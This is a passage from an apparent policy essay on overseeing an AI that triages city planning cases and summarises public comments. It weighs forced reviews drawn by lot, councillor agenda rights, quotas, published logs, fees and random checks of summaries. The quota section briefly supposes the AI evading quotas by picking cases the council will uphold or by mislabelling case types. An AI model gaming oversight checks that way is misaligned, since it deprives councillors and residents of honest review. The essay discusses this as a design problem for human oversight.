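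A free and unlimited right to force a review would also let people flood the reviewers with requests. The city could set aside ten places a month for forced reviews and draw lots when more people apply, so that the AI can't choose among them. People who lose the draw could stay in it the next month. Neighbours need the right too, since an applicant has no reason to contest a wrong approval.

Councillors need a similar power over their own agenda. Since 1910, a majority of the US House has been able to use a discharge petition to take a bill away from a committee that is holding it back. Cox and McCubbins consider the petition too burdensome to undo most blocking, but Niskanen Center's *Making the Rules of the House* reports renewed use of it. In the city, five of the 15 councillors could have the right to force one item a month onto the agenda. That would protect a minority, but each forced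 item would take up a third of the month's agenda.

### Quotas and published logs

A quota can stop the AI from ignoring a whole type of case. If each of ten types gets at least one officer review a month, the quotas take up to ten of the 50 places. With the earlier figures, a place is worth 0.12 correct decisions, while reviewing an average case adds 0.03. Ten quota cases that would not otherwise have qualified would therefore mean about 0.9 fewer correct decisions a month.

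Quotas are easy to evade if the AI chooses the cases within them. If half the council's cases had to be approvals, to correct the bias towards refusals described above, the AI could still pick approvals it expects the council to uphold. Drawing the quota cases at random prevents this, but sends the council more routine cases. Someone other than the AI should also check the labels, since the AI could otherwise get around a quota by classifying a nightclub as a restaurant.

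A published log of every kept case uses almost no review capacity until someone reads it. At a minute per entry, reading 947 entries would take one person nearly 16 hours a month, or 15 councillors about an hour each if they divided them up. The log should list the type of case, the decision, the estimated deferral gain and that day's λ. Journalists or residents could then check whether approvals in one district reach people less often than refusals in another. Applicants could also learn from detailed scores which wording avoids a review, so the city might publish the scores only after a delay. An entry with a badly wrong estimate will still look normal, so the city needs the random reviews as well as the log.

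### Fees and limits on submissions

A small fee per submission can stop a flood as large as the Italian one. At one cent each, Calderoli's amendments would have cost about €827,000. The same fee would have added only $200 to the California campaign's costs, and a dollar per comment would have added about $20,000, which an industry group could probably afford. Some people already pay far more than that for help with a single objection. Two British services sell AI-written ones for £45 and £99 (The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*). A fee high enough to stop a well-funded campaign would shut out many residents with a genuine objection.

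Limiting each verified resident to one submission treats rich and poor more equally. It would have stopped the 500 emails in the Midlands and the invented neighbours in London, but not the thousands of real supporters in Sydney. Checking 20,000 names at two minutes each would also take staff 667 hours. Peters reports that some councils are considering word limits, which would help with a 160-page critique but not with Sydney's submissions, which averaged 94 words. For legislatures, Bartolucci suggests requiring handwritten signatures or letting each party group select a limited number of amendments. The second option would leave members who disagree with their own group no way to get their amendments selected.

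The city could instead accept every comment and have an AI group them by argument, so that 20,000 letters making six points take little more of the council's time than six letters. English councils are already trialling a Google-built tool to help process planning applications, which press coverage presented partly as an answer to AI-written objections (RICS). But an AI that summarises comments again controls what the council sees. Officers could read 50 of the original letters at random to check the summary. If 10% of the letters make a point that the summary leaves out, the officers will almost certainly find it. But if only one of the 20,000 letters mentions that the site floods, the officers have a one in 400 chance of reading it.
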